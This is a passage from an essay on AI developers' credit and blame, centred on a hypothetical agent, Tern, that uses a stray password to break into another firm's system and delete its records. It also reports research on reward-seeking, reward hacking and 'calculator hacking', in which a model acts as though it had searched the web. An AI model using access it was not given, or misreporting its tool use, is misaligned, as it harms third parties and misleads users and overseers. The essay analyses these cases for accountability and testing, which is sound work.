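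It is harder to say whether a particular real model will become a reward-seeker. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of one OpenAI model sided more with their grader the longer they had been trained. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it. For now, the theory gives developers a good reason to test for reward-seeking, but it would be rash to rely on the theory instead of testing.

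### Foreseeing a kind of failure

In an invented example, a chatbot has a billion conversations a week and gives a seriously harmful answer in one of every 100,000, or about 10,000 a week. No one can predict which conversations will go wrong, but if the failures are independent and usage is steady, the developer can expect the total to fall between 9,800 and 10,200 in about 19 weeks out of 20.

The developer can predict these failures only if it knows their rate, and a small test won't reveal it. If the chatbot fails once in 100,000 conversations, a thousand test conversations give the developer a 1% chance of seeing even one failure. It would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. A company could run a thousand tests, honestly report that the chatbot had passed them all, and then see 10,000 failures if users had a billion conversations in the chatbot's first week.

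Tests of that size are now practical. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations at OpenAI. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. The share of bad replies was the forecast, which the team compared with real conversations after release.

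The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between one model and the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the team could compare it with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, the usual test was barely better than chance, at 54%, while the method was right 92% of the time.

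The method also clearly failed for GPT-5.4, where it was no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service. OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking by then, because it had first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team found that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before that model's release.

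Tern would be harder to test this way because it acts on other people's systems, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by simulating the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used a coding agent. A second model generated the tools' responses, with access to the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past responses. When a third model was asked which of two sessions was real, it picked the simulated one almost half the time. So at least one developer can simulate a coding agent's work fairly realistically, although it has far more data than a company like Larkfield would.

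A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so very rare failures need another approach. Jones and colleagues estimate such risks from requests that have not yet produced a bad answer. They measure the probability, however small, that each request will produce one, then look at how the highest probabilities grow as they add more requests. Like Schaeffer's partial credit, this shows a model getting closer to failure before it fails. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. They assume that people will make the same sorts of request after release as in the test, and someone still has to decide which bad answers to look for.

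How much all this counts against developers depends on how broadly we describe the kind of failure. Every harm is foreseeable if the description is "something will go wrong", and none is if it is "Tern will use this password on this database". A sensible description is one Larkfield could have acted on. "Tern may use access that nobody meant to give it" meets that standard, because an engineer who reads it can plant a password in a test file and see whether Tern uses it. "Tern may cause harm" is too broad to suggest any particular test or safeguard.

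Developers already get credit for foreseeing the kinds of jobs a system can do, even if they don't foresee each job. Larkfield foresaw that Tern would finish jobs like clearing a backlog of invoices. It did not foresee that Tern would clear one bookkeeper's backlog on a certain night, and nobody thinks it deserves less credit for that. A developer who claims credit for kinds of success can't fairly insist that blame requires foresight of the particular failure.

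### Risks that developers listed in advance

Developers often write down the harms they expect. The safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 covered convincing false statements, help with weapons and cyberattacks, threats to privacy, users relying too much on the model, and "risky emergent behaviors". In 2026, Reflection AI reported testing its Beam model for risks involving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and for obeying instructions that attackers hide in material it reads. It also had an outside company test for reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

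Such a list is good evidence that the company had thought of a risk. After GPT-4's launch, OpenAI could not plausibly have said it had no idea the model would make things up. But we can't tell from the list alone how likely the company thought the risk was, and a cautious lawyer might add every danger anyone has ever mentioned. A measured rate is much better evidence. If Larkfield had reported in its safety document that Tern used a planted password in 3 of 2,000 trials, the company would have foreseen the break-in in every sense that matters here. If it had written only that AI agents "may act in unintended ways", we would learn hardly anything about what Larkfield knew.

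If critics treat every risk a developer lists as an admission of guilt, developers will learn to list fewer. It would be fairer to ask what a company did about a risk after listing it, and whether other developers were already testing for risks it left out.

### Known unknowns

Larkfield might then concede that kinds of harm are sometimes predictable, but say that it couldn't tell what Tern would do with someone else's password. The usual reply is that Larkfield knew it couldn't tell. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, Alexandra Frye uses the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance (what we know we don't know) and opaque ignorance (what we cannot yet imagine). Developers know that models make things up, that they do badly in situations unlike their training data, and that people change their behaviour when a machine takes over part of a job.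 Frye argues that anyone who knows about such gaps has a duty to anticipate, monitor and respond.

The argument is that Larkfield knew Tern would meet situations it had not tested and might do serious damage in some of them, and that it could have tested more, limited Tern's access, watched it more closely or waited. If it did none of these, it chose to let other people bear a risk it had not measured. On this view, "we could not have known" doesn't excuse Larkfield, because that uncertainty was the risk it chose to take.

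The argument is stronger because Larkfield had some control over how much it knew. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people can't be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour, since it differs from human behaviour in ways that are hard to guess. Foresight therefore depends mostly on how diligently developers investigate, and at present they have little incentive to do so. Excusing them for ignorance would weaken that incentive further, because a company that tested less would have a better excuse. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw a warning from Japan, where researchers found a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in the nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster.

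The developers' best answer is that every new model will meet situations no one has tested, so a rule against releasing a model until all its harms are known would prevent any release. Delay also harms people who would have benefited from the product, though they are harder to identify than the people harmed by a release, and a cautious company may lose customers to a careless competitor. Developers can also argue that they can learn about some harms only after release. OpenAI's forecasts, for example, worked because it had real conversations to replay.

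The strength of this answer depends on the size of the harm. In the earlier example, the chatbot fails 10,000 times a week. If each of its billion weekly conversations is worth one cent to the user, a week's delay loses $10 million in benefits. If the delay also lets the developer halve the failure rate, the saving depends on what each failure costs. At an average of $20, the developer's fix saves $100,000 a week, and the delay takes almost two years to pay for itself. At $20,000, because the chatbot deletes somebody's records, the fix saves $100 million a week, and the delay pays for itself within a day. The failures are equally hard to predict in both cases. A developer that appeals to lost benefits therefore has to say how bad it thinks the failures could be, which it can't do if it hasn't investigated them.

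This calculation also leaves out who bears the harm. Larkfield and its customers benefit from an early launch, while the company whose records disappeared got nothing and never agreed to the risk. Delay is rarely the only option, either. Larkfield could have launched on time but blocked Tern from logging in to any system the customer had not named. That would have slightly reduced the benefit and prevented the break-in without anyone having to predict it.

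A developer also can't settle the matter by pointing out that its competitors don't test for such things either. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one at the time, but the court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost without it, and found the tug's owners at fault. The planted-password test is a similarly small precaution that might take an engineer an afternoon.

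The developers' case still holds for harms that really were unimaginable. No one can test for a harm that no one has thought of, and it would be unfair to blame the first company to train on insecure code for not foreseeing what Betley and colleagues found by accident. Frye draws on the business ethicist Daryl Koehn to argue that we should judge a company less harshly for such outcomes, but that it must then put things right, compensate the victims and say openly what happened. The excuse also works only once for each kind of harm, because everyone in the industry knows about it after the first incident.

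The argument from lost benefits creates a problem for developers too. To say that a delay would deprive people of something valuable, Larkfield has to predict what Tern will do for customers it has never met, in jobs it has never tested. If Larkfield can't foresee the harms because Tern has too many possible uses, it can't be very sure of the benefits either.

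## Views on which credit and blame have different conditions

The arguments for and against Larkfield mostly assume the first premise of the consistency argument, that credit and blame require the same degree of control and foresight. Some philosophers reject this premise. If they are right, it could be fair to give Larkfield more credit than blame, or more blame than credit, even if it had as much control over the break-in as over the useful work. But they disagree about whether credit or blame is easier to deserve.

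### Carelessness and effort

In *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) start from traditional theories of blame, under which a reckless or negligent person can be responsible for a bad result without intending it. Credit for a good result requires more, since the person must make some effort, show some talent or sacrifice something to bring it about.

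They apply this to people who use language models. A student who hands in an exam paper that ChatGPT wrote deserves little credit, because the student did little. Someone who carelessly publishes false text from the same program may still deserve blame for the harm, even if producing the text took little work. John Danaher, a co-author, quotes the published summary on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, according to which generative AI makes credit harder to earn but leaves the standards for blame unchanged. Earp and colleagues tested the thesis on the public in 2024.

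The paper says little about developers. It recommends that they warn people about inaccurate outputs, put disclaimers on text that may mislead, and moderate content better, but it does not discuss how much credit they deserve. We can work that out by applying the paper's conditions to Larkfield.

Unlike the student, Larkfield put in effort. Its engineers designed the rewards, trained Tern and measured how long it could keep going. But the effort has to be directed at the result. Suppose Tern is also good at reading smudged handwriting in old ledgers, which nobody at Larkfield had aimed for or checked. Larkfield deserves less credit for this skill than for the persistence, although the same months of work produced both. Credit also depends on talent. If any company with the same chips and published methods would have got the same persistence, much of the talent belongs to whoever invented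 the methods.

None of this effort is a defence against blame, because Larkfield could have worked extremely hard on persistence and still been careless about passwords. Its talent may even count against it, since we expect more of experts. We might forgive a hobbyist for not thinking of the planted-password test, but testing models is the job of Larkfield's engineers.

A company deserves credit for safety under the same conditions as credit for ability. A careless company's model may do no harm through luck. So if Tern had gone a year without touching anybody else's records, Larkfield would deserve credit for that only if it had worked for it, for example by giving up a month's sales to run more tests.

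So the thesis affects developers differently from users. Users of a language model can deserve blame without deserving credit, because the model saves them the effort but they still have a duty to take care. Developers still have to put in the effort as well as take care. Larkfield can therefore deserve both credit for Tern's persistence and blame for the break-in, or credit alone if it took reasonable care. But it can't cite the thesis as a reason why developers should generally get more credit than blame, because the thesis makes blame easier to deserve than credit.

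It's also doubtful that the thesis gives credit and blame separate standards. A bookkeeper who gets the sums right is paid for it but not usually admired. Perhaps we blame people when their work is worse than we can reasonably expect, credit them when it is better, and do neither for a wide range of ordinary competence in between. If so, credit and blame have different thresholds on the same scale, and Larkfield's place on that scale depends on a single set of facts about what it knew and did.

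The paper's advice on disclosure also applies well to developers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want authors to state whether, how and why they used a language model, and to attach the prompts and the resulting text. Readers can then judge how much of the work was the authors' own. Porsdam Mann and colleagues used ChatGPT to brainstorm the paper and made these disclosures themselves. The equivalent for Larkfield would be a launch post explaining which training choices produced Tern's persistence and how well its engineers understood why those choices worked.

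### The ability to do otherwise

Susan Wolf, the philosopher Fischer and Ravizza were answering with their stories of Martha and Joe, defends the opposite asymmetry. In *Asymmetrical Freedom* (Wolf, 1980), she argues that people deserve blame only if they could have acted differently, but can deserve praise even if they could not. A blog essay, *Wolf's "Asymmetrical Freedom"* (2021), quotes her examples from everyday speech. "He couldn't hurt a fly" is a compliment. If a friend gives you a present and says "I couldn't resist", you take it as a sign of strong friendship rather than a weak will.

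Wolf reasons that someone who acts well would need to be able to act differently only if there were a good reason to, and in the actual situation there isn't one. Someone who acts badly does have a good reason to act differently, and to deserve blame, they must have been able to act on it in that situation.

Wolf later derived the different conditions for credit and blame from a single requirement, as Russell (2024) explains in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"*. A responsible person must be able to do the right thing for the right reasons. Anyone who does so has that ability, but a wrongdoer is to blame only if they had it and failed to use it. Wolf thinks JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, is not to blame for his cruelty, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that cruelty is wrong. Rose, a professor who watches television when she should be grading papers, is to blame, because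 she can see what she ought to do and nothing prevents her from doing it.

Dana Nelkin defended a similar view in a 2011 book. Rosell (2014), in a review of *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility, by Dana K. Nelkin*, describes two of her arguments. One is about fairness. Blame exposes people to harm, so it seems fair only if they had a chance to avoid it, whereas nobody complains of having had no chance to avoid doing good. The other argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can":

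1. If people deserve blame for an act, they ought not to have done it.
2. If they ought not to have done it, they could have refrained.
3. So if they deserve blame for it, they could have refrained.

The same steps don't show that praise requires the ability to do otherwise. If people who deserve praise for an act ought to have done it, it follows only that they were able to do it, which we already knew because they did it.

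Mayr's *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry* (2019) supports a restricted version of the asymmetry between credit and blame by pointing out that moral norms can forbid us to treat some acts as options. An accountant who is too honest to consider forging a receipt can deserve praise for that honesty, even if forgery was never a real possibility.

Wolf's view is the most direct philosophical support for the pattern critics complain about. Larkfield could say that any training method good enough to produce a useful agent also produces a stubborn one, so it could not have avoided either Tern's persistence or the break-in. If Wolf is right, the lack of an alternative would excuse Larkfield for the break-in without taking away its credit for the persistence.

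However, even if the stubbornness was unavoidable, Larkfield could, for example, have run further tests, set tighter limits on Tern's access or launched later.

Larkfield might answer that a competitor was about to release a similar model. Even if customers would have gotten such a model anyway, that wouldn't show that Larkfield was unable to hold back its own. Commercial pressure may still reduce Larkfield's blame somewhat, since Wolf treats the ability to do otherwise as a matter of degree. A company that would have gone bankrupt if it had waited a month seems less blameworthy than one that would have lost a few orders.

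Larkfield could also claim to be like JoJo, with a culture so fixed on growth that nobody there could see why other people's records mattered. But then Larkfield wouldn't qualify for praise either, because Wolf's condition for praise requires being able to do the right thing for the right reasons.

Even the lenient rule for praise may not apply to Larkfield. On Nelkin's version, someone can be responsible for an act without having been able to do otherwise only if it was a good act done for good reasons. If Larkfield released Tern purely for the revenue, it's unclear whether the release meets that condition.

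The asymmetry has few defenders. The philosopher Gary Watson, whom Russell quotes, wrote in 2013 that as far as he knew, Wolf and Nelkin were its only adherents. R. Jay Wallace argues that blame requires only a general ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, even if the person could not have used it on that occasion. Similarly, we can reasonably expect a professional athlete to make an easy catch, even on a day when the athlete drops it. By that standard, Larkfield could be blamed if it was generally able to test its models properly, even if something had prevented it from doing so this time.

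Rosell objects that an undeserved A is as unfair as an undeserved F. He asks why blame can't depend on things outside a person's control if praise can. Nelkin can answer that blame does more damage, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* agrees that misplaced blame feels deeply unfair, partly because blame is unpleasant and harmful. But this answer is about how we may treat people, and Nelkin accepts that whether someone is blameworthy is a separate question from whether we should punish them. The "ought implies can" argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much blame hurts, but it doesn't excuse a company that could have refrained from the harmful act.

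### Harm and help as side effects

Ordinary judgements can differ between good and bad outcomes even when the person judged has the same knowledge and alternatives. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and says he only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment suffers. The other story is the same except that the program helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

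Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the benefit said he had not helped it intentionally.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story, in case the result reflected a special attitude to companies. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill orders a squad to the top. In one version the order moves soldiers into the line of fire and some die, and in the other it moves them out of danger. This time 77% called the harm intentional, and 70% called the rescue unintentional. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

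These were small samples from one park, but the differences were large. The results show how people judge, which doesn't settle what anyone deserves. Knobe wrote that ordinary language is not the final authority even on what "intentionally" means.

There is still a good reason to blame the chairman for the harm without praising him for the benefit. In one story, he knew the program would harm the environment, which was a reason to stop, and ignored it. In the other, the benefit to the environment was a reason to go ahead, but he acted only for the money. He is equally indifferent in both stories. That is enough for blame, because all we ask of people is that they not knowingly do this sort of harm without a good enough reason. He doesn't deserve praise for the benefit because it didn't come from any concern for the environment.

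Philosophers disagree about why people also call the harm *intentional*. Knobe suggested that the difference in praise and blame may explain it. In his data, judgements of praise or blame had a correlation of 0.53 with judgements of intention, which fits that idea but can't show which comes first. The survey *The Knobe Effect* sorts the explanations by whether they appeal to our concept of intentional action. Adams and Steadman's explanation appeals instead to how people understand remarks in conversation. They argue that saying the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally sounds like an excuse, so people who want to blame him avoid saying it. In his reply, Knobe notes that they accept his finding about how people talk but question what it shows.

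Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, proposes that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts for profit, and that they regard knowingly accepted costs as intentional. The benefit involves no such cost. Holton (2011), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, says that we break a norm intentionally if we know we are breaking it, but follow one intentionally only if it guides us. Holton's explanation matches the reason for blaming the chairman without praising him. If Adams and Steadman are right, we learn less about the chairman's mind from the word "intentionally" than it seems, but people still blamed him much more than they praised him.

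Larkfield isn't quite in the chairman's position, because the chairman knew that the harm would happen. If Larkfield never looked at what Tern does with stray passwords, its fault is carelessness, which Knobe's stories don't test. But the case would be close to the harm story if a manager had told the board that Tern occasionally used planted passwords in trials, and the board had replied that it only cared about the launch date. The harm would have been a risk rather than a certainty, but "the break-in was only a side effect" would still be a poor excuse.

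The help story is relevant to some of the good that companies claim to do. Suppose Tern lets small charities keep proper accounts for the first time, and Larkfield's staff knew this would happen but didn't care. Knobe's participants would probably give Larkfield little praise. They might still admire Tern's persistence, which was Larkfield's aim rather than a side effect.

| View | Which is easier to deserve | What it requires | What it implies for ability claims | What it implies for harm denials |
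|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porsdam Mann and colleagues | Blame | Effort, talent or sacrifice for credit; carelessness for blame | Fair for abilities the developer worked towards | "We didn't intend it" fails if the developer was careless |
| Wolf and Nelkin | Praise | An alternative for blame, but not for right acts done for the right reasons | Can be fair even if the developer had no alternative | Succeed only if the developer could not have tested, restricted or delayed the model |
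| Knobe's participants | Blame | Knowing indifference brings much blame and little praise | Weak for benefits the developer didn't care about | "It was a side effect" fails if the developer knew about it |

### Different conditions and the same facts

Critics can accept any of these asymmetries and still object to what Larkfield published. Different conditions for credit and blame might justify different verdicts, but they can't justify contradictory statements about how much control Larkfield had. Airline pilots need better eyesight than drivers, so the same person can be fit to drive and unfit to fly. But that person would contradict themselves if they told the airline their vision was perfect and told an optician it was poor.

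The same is true if, as Vilhauer holds, the only difference is that blame needs stronger evidence of control than praise does. In his examples, neuroscientists secretly put devices into the brains of two men, Skip and Pip, and each device might take over one decision. Skip then commits a murder, and Pip rescues a man from a shark. Vilhauer would not inflict severe blame on Skip even if there were a 99% chance that the device had done nothing, but he would allow harmless praise for Pip even if that chance were only 1%.

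These are very different standards of proof, but neither changes the odds that a device took over. An engineer who examined a device and gave one probability to people deciding on praise and another to people deciding on blame would be misreporting the evidence. The same applies to what Larkfield tells others about its own control.

The best reply is that Larkfield's two statements are consistent. The launch post describes a general tendency that Larkfield trained for and measured, while the incident statement describes one event that Larkfield did not expect. A company can control how persistent a model is without controlling which password the model tries on a particular night. And if credit depends on effort while blame depends on carelessness, we should expect a launch post and an incident statement to mention different facts.

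This reply works for the two sentences that Larkfield published. It would fail if the company had said at launch that it trained Tern to get past obstacles and had later said that nothing in its training encouraged this, because both statements would be about the same tendency.

The reply also implies that Larkfield should have said more than it did. If blame depends on carelessness, the victim learns little from the word "unexpectedly", because careless people are often surprised. The victim would need to know what steps Larkfield had taken to find out how Tern behaves around other people's passwords. A fuller statement, already true on launch day, might read: "We rewarded Tern for finishing blocked tasks and tested how long it could keep working, but we did not test what it does with passwords that belong to someone else."

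## The view that no one deserves either credit or blame

On all the views so far, Larkfield could deserve credit, blame or both. Another possibility is that training leaves nobody with enough control over a model to deserve either. Some philosophers think that nobody ever deserves praise or blame for anything. The narrower argument about AI is that people are usually responsible for what their machines do, but machines that learn are an exception.

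### Matthias and the loss of control

The best-known version is in *The responsibility gap*, which Andreas Matthias published in 2004. He starts with ordinary objects such as candles. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. For more complicated machines, the operating manual draws this line. By listing what the machine will do, it passes control from the maker to the operator. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

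1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the particular facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the maker or the operator has this control.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so nobody can list in advance what it will do. *Here the maker and the operator both lose control.*
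4. So there are things the machine does for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias describes the loss in the third step as gradual. A programmer who writes every line can find and fix every error. A neural network has no such lines, so the programmer has to test it to find out what it has learned. A machine that keeps learning in use may change after the tests, and it has to make mistakes to learn. Finally, an agent may act where its maker can't see it. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting. He argues that we can't justly hold the manufacturer responsible, because it could not have predicted or prevented this.

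Tern fits this argument less well than the lift does. The lift keeps learning after installation, whereas developers usually fix a language model's numbers before release, so Larkfield could have tested the same model that its customers would use. (Agents can still change in other ways. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can rewrite a file of its own instructions.)

The first premise is also very demanding. Matthias takes his idea of control from Fischer and Ravizza, but their guidance control doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. Because he requires knowledge of particular facts, he also dismisses statistical predictions. He says that even if we knew that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this wouldn't rule out errors, so it wouldn't help us assign responsibility. But as with the chatbot that fails once in 100,000 conversations, a known failure rate is enough to act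 on. For example, the manufacturer could add a button that calls a second lift.

### Sparrow's process of elimination

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It makes no targeting error and has a reason, perhaps that prisoners are expensive to guard. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow looks for someone to charge instead:

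1. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent. *They lose control once the aircraft learns from experience and makes choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.*
2. The commander is not responsible. *The commander loses control once the aircraft chooses its own targets*, because orders then influence what it does without determining it.
3. The aircraft is not responsible, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and it can't suffer in the way that punishment requires.
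4. There are no other candidates, so nobody is responsible.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't control but are too young to answer for them.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies similar reasoning to AI agents that commit crimes, since the developer and the user can't predict what the agent will do and the agent has no legal personhood. But Sparrow's argument would not give Larkfield much of a defence. He concludes that armies should not use a weapon if nobody can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He also accepts that programmers can be responsible if they were negligent, so we would still have to ask whether Larkfield was careless. And he holds an officer who orders artillery fire responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk.

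Sparrow's argument by elimination also works only if responsibility is all or nothing. He rules out each candidate for lacking full control, but several people with partial control might each deserve part of the blame. Larkfield chose Tern's rewards, and the bookkeeping-software firm gave Tern access to old files. Neither choice makes either company wholly responsible for the break-in, but each might still be partly responsible.

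### Losing the credit too

In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm described the counterpart of Matthias's gap, an *achievement gap*. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how much the person contributed to it other than by luck, what they gave up for it, and how freely they acted. They worry mainly about workers whose tasks machines take over, but one of their examples is about developers. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, using strategies that surprised its makers. Danaher and Nyholm accept that the programmers created AlphaGo and supervised its use, but deny that the programmers were meaningfully responsible for its winning moves.

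The same reasoning applies to Tern. If training breaks the link between Larkfield's choices and the break-in, it also breaks the link between those choices and Tern's persistence, because the same training produced both. Larkfield can't rely on the gap to escape blame for the break-in and still take credit for the persistence.

Larkfield would reply that it meant to produce the persistence, not the break-in. This is a good reason to give it credit, because it kept adjusting the training to get the AI to finish tasks. An archer who corrects each shot by looking at the last one deserves credit for hitting the target, even if they can't explain what their muscles are doing.

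But the reply works only if Larkfield's choices shaped Tern's behaviour through training, which contradicts the argument for a gap. If they did, Larkfield could also have used training to influence what Tern does with passwords, and it didn't. Larkfield didn't aim for the break-in, but it could still have been careless. So anyone who uses this reply to defend Larkfield's credit has to give up the claim that nobody could deserve the blame.

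Larkfield might propose a compromise in which developers deserve credit or blame only for what they measure during training. This has some merit, because Larkfield could use the completion rate to guide training and had no similar measure for passwords. But Larkfield chose what to measure, and it would also have to give up credit for every useful ability it hadn't measured, including some that customers might like best.

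Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denies that achievement gaps exist. He says there is a gap only if praise seems fitting but nobody deserves it. Suppose you receive a birthday greeting from an old friend and feel grateful, until you learn that the friend's calendar sent it automatically. Nobody deserves your thanks, but thanks no longer seem called for, so there is no gap. This seems right, but it doesn't return any credit to Larkfield. It also makes the gap in blame look less mysterious. If we learned that nobody could have prevented the break-in, we might stop looking for a culprit, although the victim would still want its records back.

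### Critics of the responsibility gap

Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps* that many scholars look for ways to "fill" responsibility gaps. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard says he thinks AI creates no such gap. He disagrees both with pessimists who want to cut back or ban AI systems and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume it exists. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine.

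Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer also doubt that AI creates a gap in accountability. There would be a gap if our ordinary standards implied that somebody should answer for a harm but didn't identify anyone who should. They argue that AI has not changed those standards as much as people fear. We already hold people responsible for things they can't fully predict. If a dog bites a visitor, for example, we ask whether its owner knew it was aggressive and whether the gate was shut.

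Peter Königs argues that those who believe in the gap need to explain more clearly when it arises, because people can be responsible for how they use a machine even when it is hard to predict. He also asks them to explain why a gap would be so bad. Sparrow's answer, in the case of war, is that we owe it to our enemies and their grieving relatives that someone can be held responsible for each death. It's less obvious that the company whose records Tern deleted needs someone to blame, rather than compensation and an explanation.

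As noted earlier, people also control whether to release an unpredictable system. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it didn't properly advertise their dangers. He adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. That may be true of lifts in a 90-floor tower, but Larkfield could have sold Tern with narrower access.

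On this view, Larkfield is to blame for taking a risk, not for the deletion itself. If a competitor released an identical model after identical tests, and none of its customers happened to leave a password exposed, the two companies would have been equally careless, just as two people who drop bricks off a roof without looking are equally careless even if only one hits somebody. The difference between the companies is luck, though Larkfield would still owe its victim more than the competitor owes anyone. Some readers will find it hard to accept that the companies are equally careless, because only Larkfield has a victim.

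Sparrow says that programmers who disclose a system's limits pass responsibility to whoever deploys it anyway. This seems fair only if the warning is specific enough to act on. If the software firm had been warned that Tern may try any password it finds, it would have known to clear out its old files.

### Different things that can be missing

People use "responsibility gap" for several problems. Filippo Santoni de Sio, whose work on human control came up earlier, and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four, which apply to Tern like this:

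| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone we can fairly blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and Tern deleted the records anyway |
| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their part in what happened | Larkfield's engineers can't say why Tern tried the password |
| Public accountability | An explanation that a public body owes to citizens | A tax office that uses Tern can't tell people why it fined them |
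| Active responsibility | People who know their duties to prevent harm and are able and willing to meet them | Nobody at Larkfield had the job of checking how Tern treats other people's systems |

Matthias's argument is about culpability. Even if it succeeded, Larkfield would still owe the victim an explanation and need to put somebody in charge of preventing the next break-in. The lack of active responsibility also comes before any lack of culpability. If Larkfield gave nobody the job of testing for break-ins, it may be hard to find a guilty employee afterwards because of how Larkfield organised its work.

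*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* divides the cases more simply, into those where we can't tell who is to blame and those where the wrong people have control. Better records might solve the first problem. The second arises if, say, Larkfield's engineers understand the danger but only the software firm can change Tern's permissions.

### Many hands and the nearest human

Responsibility can also disappear when people keep all the control but divide it among themselves. Suppose one team at Larkfield collects the training records, another sets the rewards, and a third measures how long Tern can work. A manager reads three good reports and approves the release. Each team assumes another has checked what Tern does with passwords. This is the *problem of many hands*, which is much older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*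 observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who is responsible when it fails.

When many people in one company contribute to an outcome, we can hold the company responsible, if companies can be responsible at all. This is harder when the contributors work for different companies. Krook points out that an AI agent may be following its developer's standing instructions and a user's request while also reacting to its own earlier output, to other agents and to what it finds online.

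In such a system, blame sometimes falls on the wrong person instead of disappearing. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human in a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the system and the company that built it. The safety driver in the Uber crash is only a partial example. She alone was held criminally liable, but she had also been negligent.

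The bookkeeper could easily be Tern's crumple zone. Suppose the software asks her to approve Tern's actions in batches of 200. At 15 seconds each, a batch would take her 50 minutes, and Tern was meant to save her time, so she clicks "approve all". After the break-in, the software firm can show that a human authorised every step. An essay on AIhub raises the similar worry that the myth of AI agents' autonomy hides the work people do behind them while exposing those people to liability. This is also a problem for Tigard's view, because a flexible practice of assigning responsibility can adapt to suit whoever has the best lawyers.

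### "No One to Blame"

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, looked for conditions under which nobody can be held to account for an AI system, however hard people try. They began with four barriers to accountability that earlier researchers had identified. Three are the problem of many hands, the habit of treating failures as mere bugs, and scapegoating. The fourth is "ownership without liability", in which a company claims the benefits of AI while disclaiming responsibility for its harms, and it is very close to the accusation against Larkfield.

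The team analysed 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 had a technical perspective, seven a legal one and seven a sociotechnical one. It had originally collected the interviews for a broader project. One member coded all the transcripts, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. The result was nine categories, containing 20 more specific themes:

- Structural: responsibility spread across people and organisations; actors that nobody can sanction; and rules that are unclear or that practitioners have never heard of.
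- Technological: systems that people can't understand or trace; machines that lack the capacity for moral responsibility; and oversight that can't keep up.
- Normative: shifting accountability onto others; presenting AI as inevitable or beyond human control; and putting profit or speed first.

Deflecting blame is one of the themes under shifting accountability. Companies can do it through disclaimers, terms of service and design choices that move responsibility to another company, to users or to the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues found this in 20 passages from the papers and 13 from the interviews. One engineer compared it to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined an AI developer saying it was only using someone else's component. The idea that AI is too complex or too inevitable to govern appeared in 27 passages from the papers but only four from the interviews. The team warns that these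 counts don't measure how common anything is in the world, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies deflect blame.

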